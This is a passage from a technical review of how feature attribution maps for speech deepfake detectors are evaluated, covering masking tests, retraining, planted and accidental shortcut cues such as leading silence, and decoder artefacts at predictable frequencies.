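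The second map is Grad-CAM, computed at the last convolution before the Transformer, where it is not guaranteed to match the contributions. The other two, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, approximate Shapley values, which measure a feature's average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the features. Both need a reference to represent missing sound. DeepSHAP used 20 real recordings here, and GradientSHAP used zeros.

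Different methods produced contradictory maps. For one real recording, DeepSHAP highlighted mainly the pauses and GradientSHAP mainly the speech. On average across all of ASVspoof 2019, Grad-CAM gave more importance to speech and DeepSHAP to non-speech. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) describes similar contradictions in work on machine noise, where researchers mostly judge maps by eye.

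To choose between the maps, Grinberg and colleagues replaced the n% of each clip that was brightest on the map with noise of the same variance as the clip, for n from 10 to 90, and computed the EER each time. They then repeated this with the darkest n%. A good map should give a large area under the EER curve when the brightest parts are replaced and a small one when the darkest parts are. They did not include a random order, but the two masks are the same size, so the difference between the areas helps control for how much of the clip is replaced.

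| Map | ASVspoof 2019: brightest masked | Darkest masked | Difference | In-the-Wild: brightest masked | Darkest masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 2.75 | 32.78 | 26.48 | 6.30 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 17.50 | 42.41 | 18.16 | 24.25 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 4.80 | 39.80 | 23.28 | 16.52 |
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 12.34 | 25.75 | 12.74 | 13.01 |

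GATR was best at finding sound that the detector didn't need. GradientSHAP was best at finding sound whose removal harmed detection, and it had the largest difference on both datasets. On In-the-Wild, masking GATR's brightest regions harmed detection less than masking the brightest regions of any other map.

Four further measures compare the detector's output before and after the waveform is multiplied by the map. GATR left the predicted class unchanged most often, with a fidelity of 0.998 on ASVspoof 2019 and 0.938 on In-the-Wild, while the other maps ranged from 0.882 to 0.959 and from 0.541 to 0.736 respectively. It also had the smallest average drop in confidence, 0.35 on ASVspoof 2019 against 5.68 or more for the others. But both measures favour broad maps, since a map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the clip unchanged and score perfectly. GATR raised confidence in the largest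 share of clips, 75% on ASVspoof 2019, but its average gain was smaller than that of any other map.

Grinberg and colleagues also tested the maps on PartialSpoof, where the detector's EER was 6.6%. By the RCQ measure described earlier, all the maps except GradientSHAP gave spoofed regions more than the average importance. About 51% of GATR's highest values fell in spoofed regions, against 40% to 44% for the others. GradientSHAP, which best predicted the damage from noise, was the worst at locating spoofed regions. This result counts against GradientSHAP only if the detector relies on those regions. Draelos and Carin raised the same objection to judging maps by overlap.

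Grinberg and colleagues chose GATR because it scored best on most measures, and used it to check claims others had based on a few clips. Ge and colleagues, for example, had studied 100 clips and suggested that artefacts may lie in vowels. In the fakes of ASVspoof 2019, GATR gave unstressed vowels the highest values, but consonants came second among the speech sounds. In the fakes of In-the-Wild, all vowels ranked about equally and consonants came last. The loudness results were reversed between the datasets, with quiet speech, which includes the onsets of words, ranking highest in ASVspoof 2019 and lowest in In-the-Wild. The results matched only for real recordings, where non-speech ranked highest in both datasets.

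They conclude that looking at single clips can suggest a hypothesis but cannot establish it for a dataset. Their own results show that one dataset isn't enough either, and the differences between attacks that Taylor and colleagues found also suggest this. But a large sample doesn't show which map to use. The findings on vowels and loudness come from GATR alone, and the four maps differed even on speech and silence.

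### Naming the cues and removing them

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) combined maps with human listening and masking. The study covered three detectors that share a WavLM front end but have different back ends: AASIST (4.06% EER on ASVspoof 5), CA-MHFA (5.26%) and SLS (3.98%).

The maps come from integrated gradients, the method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. If H is the clip's representation in WavLM, hᵢ one of its numbers, H′ the baseline and F the spoof score, then

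IGᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(H′ + α(H − H′)) / ∂hᵢ dα.

The averaging helps when a detector's score has levelled off. Suppose the score equals the strength of a click up to 1 and then stays at 1. For a click of strength 5, the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient map is dark. Between 0 and 5, the gradient is 1 for the first fifth of the way and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.2. Multiplying that by 5 gives 1, the click's actual effect. In general, the values add up to the difference between the clip's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

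The values therefore depend on the baseline. Staněk and colleagues used the average frame of all real training speech, computed separately for each detector and repeated at every time step. They rejected zeros because the detector might never have processed anything like them. No real recording consists of one average frame repeated, but this baseline gives the map a clear meaning, since it shows how each moment moves the score away from that of average real speech.

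The study used 100 clips. All three detectors had classified 60 correctly with high confidence and 20 wrongly with high confidence. The other 20 lay near the threshold. Three researchers marked the region with the highest values for each detector, listened to it and chose a label such as silence, breath, phoneme content or codec noise. The work took about 40 hours.

- AASIST mostly responded to non-speech and the acoustic environment. Unusually clean silence often counted as evidence of a fake, as did sudden changes in background noise.
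- CA-MHFA responded to short segments within speech, such as robotic phonemes, bursts of consonants and "s" sounds.
- SLS responded to word boundaries, unnatural cuts and anomalies in the spectrum such as missing frequency bands.

The three detectors often agreed that a clip was fake but highlighted different moments. Natural breaths were an exception and tended to count as evidence of real speech for all three.

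The annotators could see the map while they listened, and listeners who know where to look usually find something, so the masking experiments, which used the whole evaluation set, are more important evidence. The table gives the EER after each change, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR) at the original threshold, all in per cent.

| Detector and measure | No change | Silence masked | Loud phonemes masked | 1,000–1,600 Hz reduced | Loudness range compressed |
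|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, EER | 4.06 | 5.08 | 17.81 | 4.53 | 6.78 |
| AASIST, FAR | 4.06 | 99.99 | 22.41 | 3.97 | 4.61 |
| AASIST, FRR | 4.06 | 0.01 | 8.73 | 4.48 | 8.38 |
| CA-MHFA, EER | 5.26 | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 7.67 |
| CA-MHFA, FAR | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.12 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| CA-MHFA, FRR | 5.26 | 5.19 | 5.20 | 6.05 | 11.93 |
| SLS, EER | 3.98 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 4.53 | 7.32 |
| SLS, FAR | 3.98 | 47.01 | 5.64 | 4.30 | 4.18 |
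| SLS, FRR | 3.98 | 0.90 | 3.20 | 4.52 | 9.82 |

To mask silence, Staněk and colleagues replaced each non-speech frame in WavLM's output with a mixture of 10% of the original frame and 90% of average real silence. AASIST then accepted almost every fake at its old threshold, while CA-MHFA hardly changed, which fits the labels. But AASIST's EER rose by only one percentage point, so with a new threshold it would still have separated real clips from fakes almost as well. The silent frames therefore strongly affect the level of its scores for both real and fake clips, but are largely unnecessary for telling the two apart. AASIST may use other cues, the remaining 10% of the original frames, or information about the silence that WavLM had already passed to the speech frames.

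To test reliance on phonemes, Staněk and colleagues replaced the loudest speech frames with the average of their nearest unmasked neighbours. The results fit the detectors' labels badly, since CA-MHFA, which is supposed to specialise in phonemes, improved very slightly, while AASIST's EER more than quadrupled. They say AASIST's errors rose because it flags the edit itself as a spoofing artefact. In that case it should have rejected more real recordings and accepted fewer fakes, but the share of fakes it accepted rose from 4% to 22%, a larger increase than in the share of real recordings it rejected. CA-MHFA's result is easier to explain. Many of its highlighted sounds were consonants such as "s", which are usually quieter than vowels, so the mask may have missed them. Masking the frames that each map highlighted would have been a more direct test.

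Staněk and colleagues do not report masking random frames. Using the same mask on three detectors partly makes up for this, since an edit that harmed detection only because it was unnatural should affect all three. However, AASIST could still be more sensitive than the others to edits in general.

The compression test gives clearer support. In the listening study, most high-confidence errors involved heavily compressed audio, and the detectors seemed to treat its flattened loudness as a sign of synthesis. Staněk and colleagues imitated this compression by lowering the peaks of each recording and raising the overall level, which makes background noise louder. As predicted, all three detectors rejected two to three times as many real recordings as before, while the share of accepted fakes changed little.

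The effect of masking a frequency band also depends on the detector and on what is fake. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) describes tests in which either the speech or another sound event was fake. When the event was fake, every detector relied on the band from 7.2 to 8 kHz. When the speech was fake, masking everything below 0.8 kHz raised the EER of a detector based on XLS-R from 21.21% to 32.53%, more than masking any other band did. Masking the top band lowered the EER of two detectors based on audio language models, in one case from 23.74% to 21.39%. A region can therefore influence a detector's score and still make its verdicts less accurate, so measuring only accuracy can fail to reveal a cue that the detector uses.

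### A repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a map correctly shows a detector's weakness, it should also help researchers correct that weakness. In *Seeing is Believing*, Fullwood and Monrose (2025) tried to do this with an Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a network that divides a mel spectrogram into patches. They made their maps by masking alone. They slid a 21-by-21-cell mask across the spectrogram and made the map brighter wherever the mask reduced the network's confidence more.

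In one study, researchers found that the value used to fill the masking window affected the map. Zero is the usual choice, but they had normalised their spectrograms so that zero meant average energy. Filling a window with zeros during a pause therefore added sound, and the map falsely highlighted the pause. They instead used about −1.27, the value for minimal energy.

Fullwood and Monrose then compared the original detector with versions trained on randomly masked spectrograms. This technique, SpecAugment, hides frequency bands and stretches of time during training, which should stop a network from depending on small details. They counted the separate bright regions, or islands, in each map and measured their average area. The last column gives accuracy on clips that had passed through G.711, a common telephone codec, as a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification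 and 0 for guessing.

| Training | Islands per map | Average area | Accuracy after G.711 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 4.66 | 23.24 | 0.751 |
| LibriSpeech Basic | 5.44 | 44.95 | 0.552 |
| LibriSpeech Double | 3.83 | 17.86 | 0.716 |
| Switchboard Mild | 6.38 | 72.26 | 0.608 |
| Switchboard Strong | 4.83 | 18.72 | 0.702 |

Two of the four masking schemes made the islands larger, as expected, and the other two made them smaller. Whether the islands grew or shrank had no simple relation to the strength of the masking. All four schemes made the detector worse on telephone audio. The two schemes that produced the most spread-out maps had the lowest accuracy in the table, although Fullwood and Monrose associate spread-out maps with robustness.

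The original detector's maps peaked at 3,600 Hz and were moderately bright above 4,000 Hz. The telephone codec G.711 discards everything above 4,000 Hz, so the diagnosis was that the detector relied on frequencies that a telephone call removes. To fix this, Fullwood and Monrose replaced the audio above 4,000 Hz in each training clip with the same band from another, randomly chosen clip. The high band still sounded like speech but no longer indicated whether the clip was fake.

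This method, Splice, raised accuracy after G.711 from 0.751 to 0.878. The original detector reached 0.997 on clean audio, so Splice recovered (0.878 − 0.751) / (0.997 − 0.751) = 51.6% of the loss. Accuracy on clean audio fell to 0.936, as one would expect if the detector had lost a useful cue. The peak at 3,600 Hz disappeared from the maps, although a small one remained at 5,500 Hz.

The successful repair is further evidence that the detector relied on high frequencies. If it had not, making them useless in training should have had little effect on either clean or telephone audio. The four SpecAugment schemes failed, which also shows that not just any disturbance in training would have helped.

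The evidence isn't conclusive, because Splice helped against other distortions too. Accuracy rose from 0.308 to 0.600 with added noise, and from 0.115 to 0.773 after compression with Opus, a codec that barely changes how the speech sounds. The gain with noise fits the diagnosis, since noise drowns out quiet high frequencies first. The much larger gain with Opus is harder to attribute to the high band alone, and Splice may also make the detector more robust generally. Splicing the low band instead would be a good control, because if that helped just as much with telephone audio, the diagnosis would be wrong.

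### The objection from unnatural inputs

The main objection to all these experiments is that a masked clip is unlike anything in the detector's training data. The score may change because the clip is unfamiliar, whether or not the masked part was important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the first classifier failed because it had never learned to classify such images.

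The objection is stronger for deepfake detectors, because their task is to detect that something is wrong with a recording. According to Staněk and colleagues, AASIST uses unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. Replacing a segment with zeros could therefore remove one sign of a fake and add another, leaving the score unchanged. The edges of the zeroed segment are also splices, which matters for a detector trained on PartialSpoof. The same problem occurs with images. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) reports that when Gowrisankar and colleagues blanked or blurred parts of faces, detection sometimes became more accurate.

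Probabilities can also hide a real effect of masking. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* notes that saturated scores distort the deletion test. If a detector turns its score into a probability with a sigmoid, a drop in the score from 10 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Measuring the score before the sigmoid avoids this.

One way to answer the main objection is to fill the masked regions with something less disruptive. Grinberg and colleagues used noise because the detector had been trained with added noise. *From Vision to Sound* (2025) uses the background sound from which the test recordings were made. But no fill-in value is neutral for every model. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) points out that SpecAugment fills its masks with zeros, so a model trained that way has already learned to handle zero-filled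 masks.

A generative model could fill the masked part with something realistic, but it might restore the cue that the mask removed. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) makes this point with the example of a dog's snout. For speech, such a model is also a speech synthesiser, so its output may contain artefacts of its own. If a dataset has a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence, the real version can supply the missing part, which avoids this problem.

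Masking itself does some damage, so a matched control tests whether masking the highlighted region does more damage than masking a comparable one. The two regions have to match in shape as well as size. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking isolated pixels harms an image classifier partly because the pixels are isolated, so comparing scattered random pixels with one compact region is unfair. For speech, the control should mask the same number of segments, with the same lengths and preferably similar loudness. A simple way to match the shape is to use another clip's map as the mask.

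The most thorough masking experiments retrain the model on the masked data. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that a map ranked highest from every training and test image, trained new classifiers from scratch, and compared them with classifiers trained after random pixels were removed. They repeated each training five times. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random selection at finding the important pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average over noisy copies of the image, did much better.

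One weakness of retraining is that it tests a new network, which may rely on different cues from the original. If two cues in a clip carry the same information and masking removes one, the retrained detector can use the other, and the removed cue will seem unimportant. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the shape of the mask can also become a cue. If the map highlights pauses in fakes and vowels in real speech, the new detector can tell the classes apart by where the masked regions fall. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the procedure has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

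*Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an alternative that needs only one training run. Randomly masked examples are included in the original training, so the detector has already been trained on masked clips when it is tested on them. But the results of Fullwood and Monrose suggest that this can change what a detector relies on, sometimes considerably and in unexpected directions. The method is therefore an option for building a new detector, but not for explaining one already in use.

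## Experiments with known cues and dataset shortcuts

Masking measures whether a region affects the score, but the experimenter still doesn't know which cue the detector uses and so has no correct answer to check the map against. A known cue makes that check possible. Suppose every fake in a training set contains a click at a known time and nothing else distinguishes the fakes from the real recordings. A detector that does well must be using the click, so a map that is dark at that time is wrong.

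The experimenter needs to know where the cue is and that the detector depends on it. PartialSpoof gives the location of the synthetic segments, but a detector can recognise those clips by their splices instead. The experimenter can establish dependence by removing the cue, or moving it to the other class, and checking that the detector's verdicts change accordingly.

### Silence in two ASVspoof datasets

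Some datasets contain such a cue by accident. ASVspoof 2017 is a collection of genuine and replayed recordings, and only the genuine clips begin with digital silence, in which every sample is exactly zero. Chettri and Sturm, in *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, used this difference to fool several simple statistical detectors.

In the thesis *Voice biometric system security*, Chettri trained a convolutional network that did about as well as the winner of the 2017 challenge. A map from an explanation method showed that the network relied heavily on the first few milliseconds of each recording, where the data were already known to contain a cue. This agreement is much better evidence of what the network detects than a bright region alone. In *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems* (2020), Chettri, Benetos and Sturm then marked where speech starts and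 ends in every clip, and detectors that used these marks were harder to manipulate.

ASVspoof 2019 has a similar problem with the length of silence. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann et al., 2021) found that bona fide clips tend to have longer silences at both ends. Models given only the duration of each clip's leading silence reached an EER of 15.1%. Trimming the silence raised RawNet2's EER from 3.6% to 15.5%.

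The increase shows that the silence was useful to RawNet2, but not whether the network used its length or its content. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) tests these separately by masking silence and speech in turn. The proportion of silence mattered for recognising synthesised speech, while the content of the silence mattered for converted speech. A voice-conversion system may process the pauses along with the words, so the content of the pauses could be a trace of conversion. A feature map that is bright during a pause may therefore reflect a dataset shortcut in one clip and a conversion artefact in another.

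After retraining on clips without silence, the detectors' EER on the development set fell considerably, but they still had difficulty with fakes from unfamiliar, high-quality systems. Cutting out pauses and joining the remaining speech also destroys the transitions between speech and silence, so part of the loss in performance may come from the edit.

### SHAP and the number of clips behind a finding

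Ge, Patino and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Spoofing and Deepfake Detection*, found a detector that relied mainly on non-speech. They used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the family of methods that includes DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. The exact Shapley value of feature i, its average effect over all orders of adding the features, is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)),

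where n is the number of features, S runs over all subsets of the other features, and f(S) is the score when only the features in S are present.

Suppose a detector gives a spoof score of 1 if a clip has a short leading silence, a faint tone, or both, and 0 otherwise. In a clip with both cues, whichever is added first raises the score to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each cue is added first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Masking either cue alone would leave the score at 1, as if neither mattered.

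Ge and colleagues worked with four-second spectrograms of roughly 250,000 cells each, far too many to try every subset. They therefore used DeepSHAP, which replaces missing cells with averages from 20 reference clips and passes the contributions back through the network. DeepSHAP assumes that the cells are independent and that the model is linear.

Ge and colleagues show figures for four clips from ASVspoof 2019 and two detectors. In two of the clips, PC-DARTS, a small network whose structure came from an automatic search, had its largest values in non-speech. The other detector, 2D-Res-TSSDNet, relied more on speech in the one clip where they compared the two detectors. The finding about non-speech therefore comes from two clips and one detector. Müller and colleagues' results make it plausible, but the clips were chosen as illustrations and cannot show how common the behaviour is.

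The choice of reference clips also affects the SHAP values. The references came from the same class as the clip under study or, if it was fake, from the same attack. SHAP values add up to the difference between the clip's score and the references' average score, and with references chosen this way, that difference is close to zero for a typical clip. If every fake from one attack starts with a short silence, the references do too, so the map will show little contribution from that silence.

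In *Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection*, Ge, Todisco and Evans (2022) used a larger and less selective sample. They trained a separate detector for each of the six attacks in the ASVspoof 2019 training set, examined 100 random clips per attack, and used zeros as the reference. For attack A01, a detector working on the waveform highlighted vowels, while one working on spectrograms often highlighted the first half second. They suggest the pattern in the spectrogram detector arises because A01 has consistently shorter leading silences than real speech. Lengthening those silences would test this, since it should lower the spectrogram detector's score but not the waveform detector's.

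### Planting a cue on purpose

In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) control the shortcut by systematically altering the data so that a cue is associated with one class. As their title indicates, the resulting detectors can look perfect or do worse than guessing.

An invented example shows how one detector can use both real artefacts and a planted cue. Evidence from real artefacts contributes an average of 1 to the spoof score for fakes and −1 for real clips. The cue, if present, adds 4 points. The scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the class averages are d apart, the equal error rate (EER) is Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

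| Cue in the test data | Average score, fakes | Average score, real clips | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| in fakes, as in training | 5 | −1 | 0.13% |
| in neither class | 1 | −1 | 16% |
| in real clips only | 1 | 3 | 84% |

All three rows use the same detector. An EER well above 50% is particularly informative, because a detector that did not use the cue would be unlikely to get most verdicts wrong.

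*Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) studies shortcuts in anti-spoofing and voice biometrics, treating the classifier as a black box. Such experiments need only the classifier's scores, which makes them a useful check on feature maps. If reversing a cue reverses the detector's verdicts, the experimenter knows that the detector depends on that cue and can check whether a map for the same clip highlights it.

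### Adding silence to the test clips

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) try to separate reliance on a shortcut from ordinary sensitivity to new conditions. They distinguish between traces inherent to synthesis, side effects of a particular production process (such as its pauses or loudness), and changes unrelated to whether the audio is real or fake, such as telephone coding. They define a detector as having a shortcut dependency if a side effect correlates with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation encodes that side effect.

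The detector combines XLS-R with a back end called RawGAT-ST. Rubio and colleagues trained it in five ways, using ASVspoof 2019 either alone or together with ASVspoof 5. Some versions used only RawBoost, a technique that adds noise and distortion to the training clips. Others used a wider mix of changes, including trimming silence.

They then changed the test clips without retraining. They added four seconds of zeros or white noise at the start or end, removed frequency bands, reduced the sampling rate, mixed in noise at three levels and changed the peak loudness. They measured a detection cost at a threshold fixed on the unchanged clips and reported the relative increase δ:

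δ = (cost after − cost before) / cost before.

The table gives the results on ASVspoof 2019 when only the fakes start with four seconds of zeros. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Training | Cost before | δ | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, RawBoost, XLS-R frozen | 0.109 | +1.43 | 0.26 |
| 2019, RawBoost | 0.004 | +63.73 | 0.26 |
| 2019, silence trimmed | 0.203 | +0.49 | 0.30 |
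| 2019 and 5, RawBoost | 0.006 | +15.60 | 0.10 |
| 2019 and 5, silence trimmed | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

Rubio and colleagues conclude that the detector in the second row relies heavily on non-speech and that trimming during training removes this dependence. The direction of the effect supports their conclusion about reliance on non-speech. Adding zeros to both classes gave almost the same δ, +63.07, so the drop in performance came mainly from the fakes, as expected if the detector treats a long silence as evidence of real speech. White noise had the same effect as zeros, so the effect did not depend on perfect digital silence.

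The factor of 64 exaggerates the difference between the detectors because the starting cost was close to zero. In absolute terms, the cost rose by about 0.25 in the second row and 0.10 in the third. The detector trained with trimming on ASVspoof 2019 therefore relied less on silence, but still relied on it. Its cost was also higher both before and after the change.

The same arithmetic affects the comparison with ASVspoof 2021. For white noise at the start, δ fell from +65.95 on the 2019 fakes to +0.67 on the 2021 fakes, which Rubio and colleagues describe as a sharp drop. The baseline cost on the 2021 data was 0.302, so the absolute increase was about 0.20, compared with 0.26 on the 2019 data.

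They also don't explain how the added silence fits into an input of about four seconds. If the detector received only the first four seconds, it would have processed almost nothing but padding. This probably didn't happen, because a detector that gives every clip the same verdict has a normalised cost of at least 1.

Interpreting the other changes requires assumptions about where the artefacts are. Removing everything below 2 kHz from both classes produced the largest δ in the experiment, +71.43, for the detector in the fourth row. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of genuine traces, since all five detectors got worse. But all five would also have got worse if they had learned a low-frequency shortcut.

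Rubio and colleagues did not examine maps, but their detectors would be a good way to test one. The versions in the second and third rows have the same architecture but depend on silence to different degrees. If a map gives the leading silence the same importance in both, it misses a difference that appears in their scores.

### Speaker identity, a cue without a place

A voice can also become a shortcut. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) points out that synthesisers often drift towards a characteristic voice, which a detector may learn to recognise instead of more general artefacts. This cue would be spread over all the voiced speech in a clip. A map of a detector that relied on it would probably highlight energetic speech, as many published maps do, and nobody could judge whether any single region was right or wrong.

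Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, propose a measure that needs no location. Let p be the detector's probability that clip A is fake, and ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)). A separate speaker-recognition model gives the similarity cos(A, Sᵢ) between the voice in the clip and that of another speaker Sᵢ. The adjusted probability is

pᵢ = σ(ℓ + 5 · cos(A, Sᵢ)),

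where σ is the sigmoid function. The *Identity Sensitivity Score* (ISS) is the interquartile range of pᵢ over ten other speakers. On ASVspoof 2019, the median ISS of wrongly classified clips was 29 times that of correctly classified ones for AASIST and 52 times for RawNet2.

However, the formula can't establish that the detectors respond to the voice. It changes the score after the detector has produced it, without giving the detector a different voice to score. A detector that ignored voices would get the same ISS for a clip as one that relied on them, if both gave the clip the same probability.

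Much of the difference in ISS between right and wrong verdicts also follows from the sigmoid. A small change in similarity, Δcos, changes the probability by approximately p(1 − p) · 5 · Δcos. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, an uncertain clip gets an ISS about 25 times as high as a confident one for the same range of voices. Errors are common among uncertain clips, so the closeness of p to 0.5 predicted AASIST's errors almost as well as the ISS did, with an area under the curve of 0.936 compared with 0.954.

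Dar and Ross therefore also changed the sound itself. For each detector, they took 500 correctly accepted real recordings, half with the highest ISS and half with the lowest, and used the voice-conversion system FreeVC to give them another speaker's voice. AASIST's fake probability changed by 0.107 on average in the high group and 0.006 in the low group. For RawNet2, the average changes were 0.040 and 0.001.

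This is an intervention, but it changes more than the speaker. Conversion turns a real recording into a synthetic one, so the score should rise even if the detector does not use speaker identity. The probabilities in the high group are also further from 0 and 1, so the same amount of evidence changes them more. Converting each clip to its own speaker's voice would control for the effect of conversion, and measuring ℓ instead of p would remove the effect of the sigmoid. Dar and Ross describe their results as consistent with reliance on identity, not as proof of it.

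### Artefacts at predictable frequencies

Silence and voices are shortcuts. Synthesis also leaves genuine artefacts, and *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (Liu and Liu, 2026) explains that the synthesiser's design determines where some of them appear. The decoder, the last part of a synthesiser, turns a compact representation with few values per second into a waveform with many, often using transposed convolutions. A transposed convolution with stride s inserts s − 1 zeros between neighbouring values and then slides a filter over the result.

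Take a stride of 2, a filter with the weights 1, 1, 1, and a constant input of 1. After the zeros go in, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The filter covers two ones at some positions and one at the others, so the output alternates between 2 and 1. A constant input has become a tone. In general, output position r within each group of s samples receives the weights

G_r = h[r] + h[r + s] + h[r + 2s] + …,

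where h is the filter. If these sums differ, a constant component of the input produces a pattern that repeats every s samples. Its frequencies are multiples of the layer's input rate.

OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system, produces 22,050 samples per second and has four such layers, with strides 8, 8, 2 and 2. The third and fourth layers together increase the rate by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4, so the third layer's input rate is 22,050 / 4 = 5,512.5 values per second. The third layer can therefore leave a tone at 5,512.5 Hz, regardless of the speaker or sentence.

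Other decoders predict a short spectrum for each moment and convert it to sound with an inverse Fourier transform. CosyVoice2 does this every four samples, at 24,000 samples per second, so any component that stays constant from one spectrum to the next repeats at 24,000 / 4 = 6,000 Hz. A variation at 2,000 Hz in an earlier layer can produce another tone at 2 × 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. Liu and Liu found narrow peaks near 6,000 and 10,000 Hz in the average spectrum of 200 CosyVoice2 recordings. A detector that works at 16,000 samples per second receives only the 6,000 Hz peak, because its input ends at 8,000 Hz.

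A decoder's design determines the frequencies at which a tone may appear. The tone's strength depends on the learned weights, and later layers can weaken it. Liu and Liu calculated 23 candidate frequencies for several decoders and combined the peak heights at those frequencies with other spectral measurements in a small classifier. Its EER was 0.021% on synthesisers included in its training. When they left one synthesiser out of training, the EER on that synthesiser ranged from 0.014% to 6.747%.

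### Artefacts made from real speech

In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) copy real recordings and add one specific artefact to each copy. For each artefact, they train a small classifier, called an expert, to tell the altered copies from the originals. None of the five experts trains on synthetic speech. The table gives each expert's EER on an ASVspoof 2019 attack that should contain that expert's artefact.

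| Expert | Alteration | Where the alteration is | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | shifts and shuffles, or flattens, the pitch curve | chosen voiced segments, or the whole curve | 29.38% |
| Energy | weakens 6 to 30 frames | known time | 22.98% |
| Tone | adds one or two narrow resonances | known frequency, 1 to 8 kHz | 22.86% |
| Smoothing | smooths the spectral envelope over time | whole clip | 6.62% |
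| Phase | discards the phase and rebuilds it | whole clip | 6.24% |

After calibration, each expert outputs a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours a fake. Adding the five ratios gave an EER of 19.76% on ASVspoof 2019. This is far worse than the best detectors achieve, but it is clear how much each artefact contributes to the verdict.

Negroni and colleagues used the same method to expose a shortcut by training a sixth expert only on altered silence durations. The combined EER fell to about 12%. For a system combining Tacotron 2 with the vocoder WaveRNN, the silence expert gave an average ratio of 2.27, while none of the other five exceeded 0.06. An analyst can remove this expert from the sum, which is hardly possible with a shortcut learned by a single large network.

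### Marking a map against the answer

Neither Liu and Liu nor Negroni and colleagues measured how well a detector's feature map matched the cues in their experiments. Coletta and colleagues came closest, but with only one resynthesised recording.

Both kinds of cue would make such a score easy to calculate. For a region C that contains the cue, one can define

concentration = (share of the map's total value in C) / (share of the map's area in C).

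A uniform map has a concentration of 1. If Negroni and colleagues' energy alteration affects 0.2 seconds of a four-second clip, C is 5% of the time axis, and a map with 30% of its value in C has a concentration of 6. For the OpenVoice tone, C is a narrow band around 5,512.5 Hz over the whole clip. Measuring concentration in that band requires a map with a frequency axis in hertz, which a feature map from a detector based on wav2vec 2.0 lacks.

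The energy alteration is especially useful because it makes the sound quieter. A map that only follows loudness gets darker there, while an accurate map of a detector that relies on the drop should get brighter. A planted click can't distinguish between these maps because it is both loud and informative.

Experimenters should vary the cue's position between clips, because a map that is always bright at the start would otherwise pass the test whenever the cue is there. Computing maps for a second detector trained without the cue also helps. If both detectors' maps highlight the cue, it may simply stand out in the audio. Choosing the layer and channel beforehand guards against a chance match.

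Negroni and colleagues' experts cannot be the detectors in this test. Four of the five receive summary measurements or a one-dimensional spectral profile, so they have no feature map over time and frequency. The experimenter would have to run the altered recordings through an ordinary detector. If that detector does not respond to the alteration, a dark map is correct, and the experimenter must train the detector on the altered clips before testing the map.

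### From planted cues to real ones

A planted cue is often easier to find than a real artefact. To imitate tonal artefacts, Negroni and colleagues turned the speech down and added resonances so strong that a few peaks dominated the signal. The tone expert responded very strongly to speech from the vocoder WaveGlow, with average ratios of about 3 in SpoofCeleb, a dataset of speech from uncontrolled recordings. But for GlowTTS with the vocoder HiFi-GAN in ASVspoof 5, its average ratio was −0.22, lower than the −0.13 for real speech. HiFi-GAN is one of the decoders for which Liu and Liu calculated candidate frequencies. Either HiFi-GAN's tones were very weak in these clips, or the expert had learned to recognise only the exaggerated version.

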